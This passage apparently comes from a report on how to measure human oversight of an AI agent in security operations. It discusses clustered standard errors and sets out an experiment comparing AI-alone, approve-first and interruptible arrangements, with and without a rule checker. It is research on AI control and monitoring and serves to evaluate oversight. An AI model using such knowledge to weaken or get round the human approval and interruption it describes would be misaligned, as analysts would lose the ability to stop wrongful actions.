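Doubling the number of analysts doubles the information, while doubling the number of emails each analyst judges adds about 15%. One analyst never provides more information than 1/ρ, or 10, independent decisions, however many emails they judge.

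The judgements are also clustered by email. The trial's 835 judgements of malicious emails concerned only 11 original emails, about 76 each. If judgements of the same email also had a correlation of 0.1, the 835 would provide only about as much information as 98 independent judgements.

For live records, the clusters are organisations. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, allowing for clustering by organisation raised one standard error about 19-fold, from 0.004 to 0.075. This is equivalent to dividing the number of independent observations by roughly 350.

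*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes how to calculate standard errors that account for clustering. These standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. A trial that assigned ten SOCs to supervision or automation would have only ten clusters, so it would have this problem even if it recorded a million alerts.

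### A design that separates the causes

The following experiment would vary a person's authority and the rule checker separately, with everything else as similar as possible.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Authority | AI alone; a person approves first; AI acts at once and a person can stop it |
| Rule checker | Off or on |
| Incidents | 120 on a network of virtual machines: 30 familiar attacks, 30 novel attacks and 60 harmless events |
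| Analysts | 60 professionals, each supervising 24 incidents, 6 in each of the four supervised conditions |
| AI | One fixed version with the same instructions, tools, permissions, information and spending limit |
| Runs | Each incident three times in each of the six conditions, or 2,160 in total |

Each analyst works four sessions in random order, one condition per session. Several incidents run at once so that requests queue. Mixing conditions within a session would let a slow approval in one condition delay a response in another. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends choosing the unit of randomisation to avoid this kind of interference. At 15 minutes per incident, an analyst would work for at most six hours.

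Only the threshold setting should differ between conditions. The researchers would tune it for each condition on separate practice incidents, so that both meet the same limit on wrongful actions. They could also run the AI alone at the supervised threshold to show how much of any difference in results comes from the threshold.

Another easy addition would be a condition in which software approves every request after a waiting time copied from the analysts' records. This would separate the effect of the analysts' judgement from the effect of the delay. If containment falls as far as it does with real analysts, the delay explains the loss. If it falls less, the analysts are probably rejecting correct actions.

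The logs need to record each approval separately from its execution, because a firewall error can stop an approved action. When the AI acts first and an analyst can intervene, Hsu and colleagues suggest also measuring how long the analyst takes to acknowledge a problem and then to gain competent control.

Using the same incidents in every condition allows paired comparisons. The most informative incidents are those that one arrangement contains and another fails to contain. A mixed-effects regression would estimate how much results vary between analysts and between incidents. Results for familiar and novel attacks would be reported separately.

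Even this experiment could detect only fairly large effects. If about 70% of attacks are contained and ρ is 0.1, it would at best have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points between approval and automation. At the stricter significance level of 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims, the difference would have to be about 14 points. To detect whether the rule checker changes the value of approval, the change would have to be nearly 20 points. Detecting a 3-point effect of approval would need about 13 times as many runs.

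If a condition produced no wrongful actions in its 360 runs, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.8% on their rate. But if the three runs of each incident always ended the same way, there would be only 120 independent results, and the limit would be 2.5%.

Half the incidents are attacks, far more than in a real SOC, so the analysts would probably be more alert than usual. Longer shifts filled with routine, harmless requests would make the test more realistic, but would take many more analyst hours.
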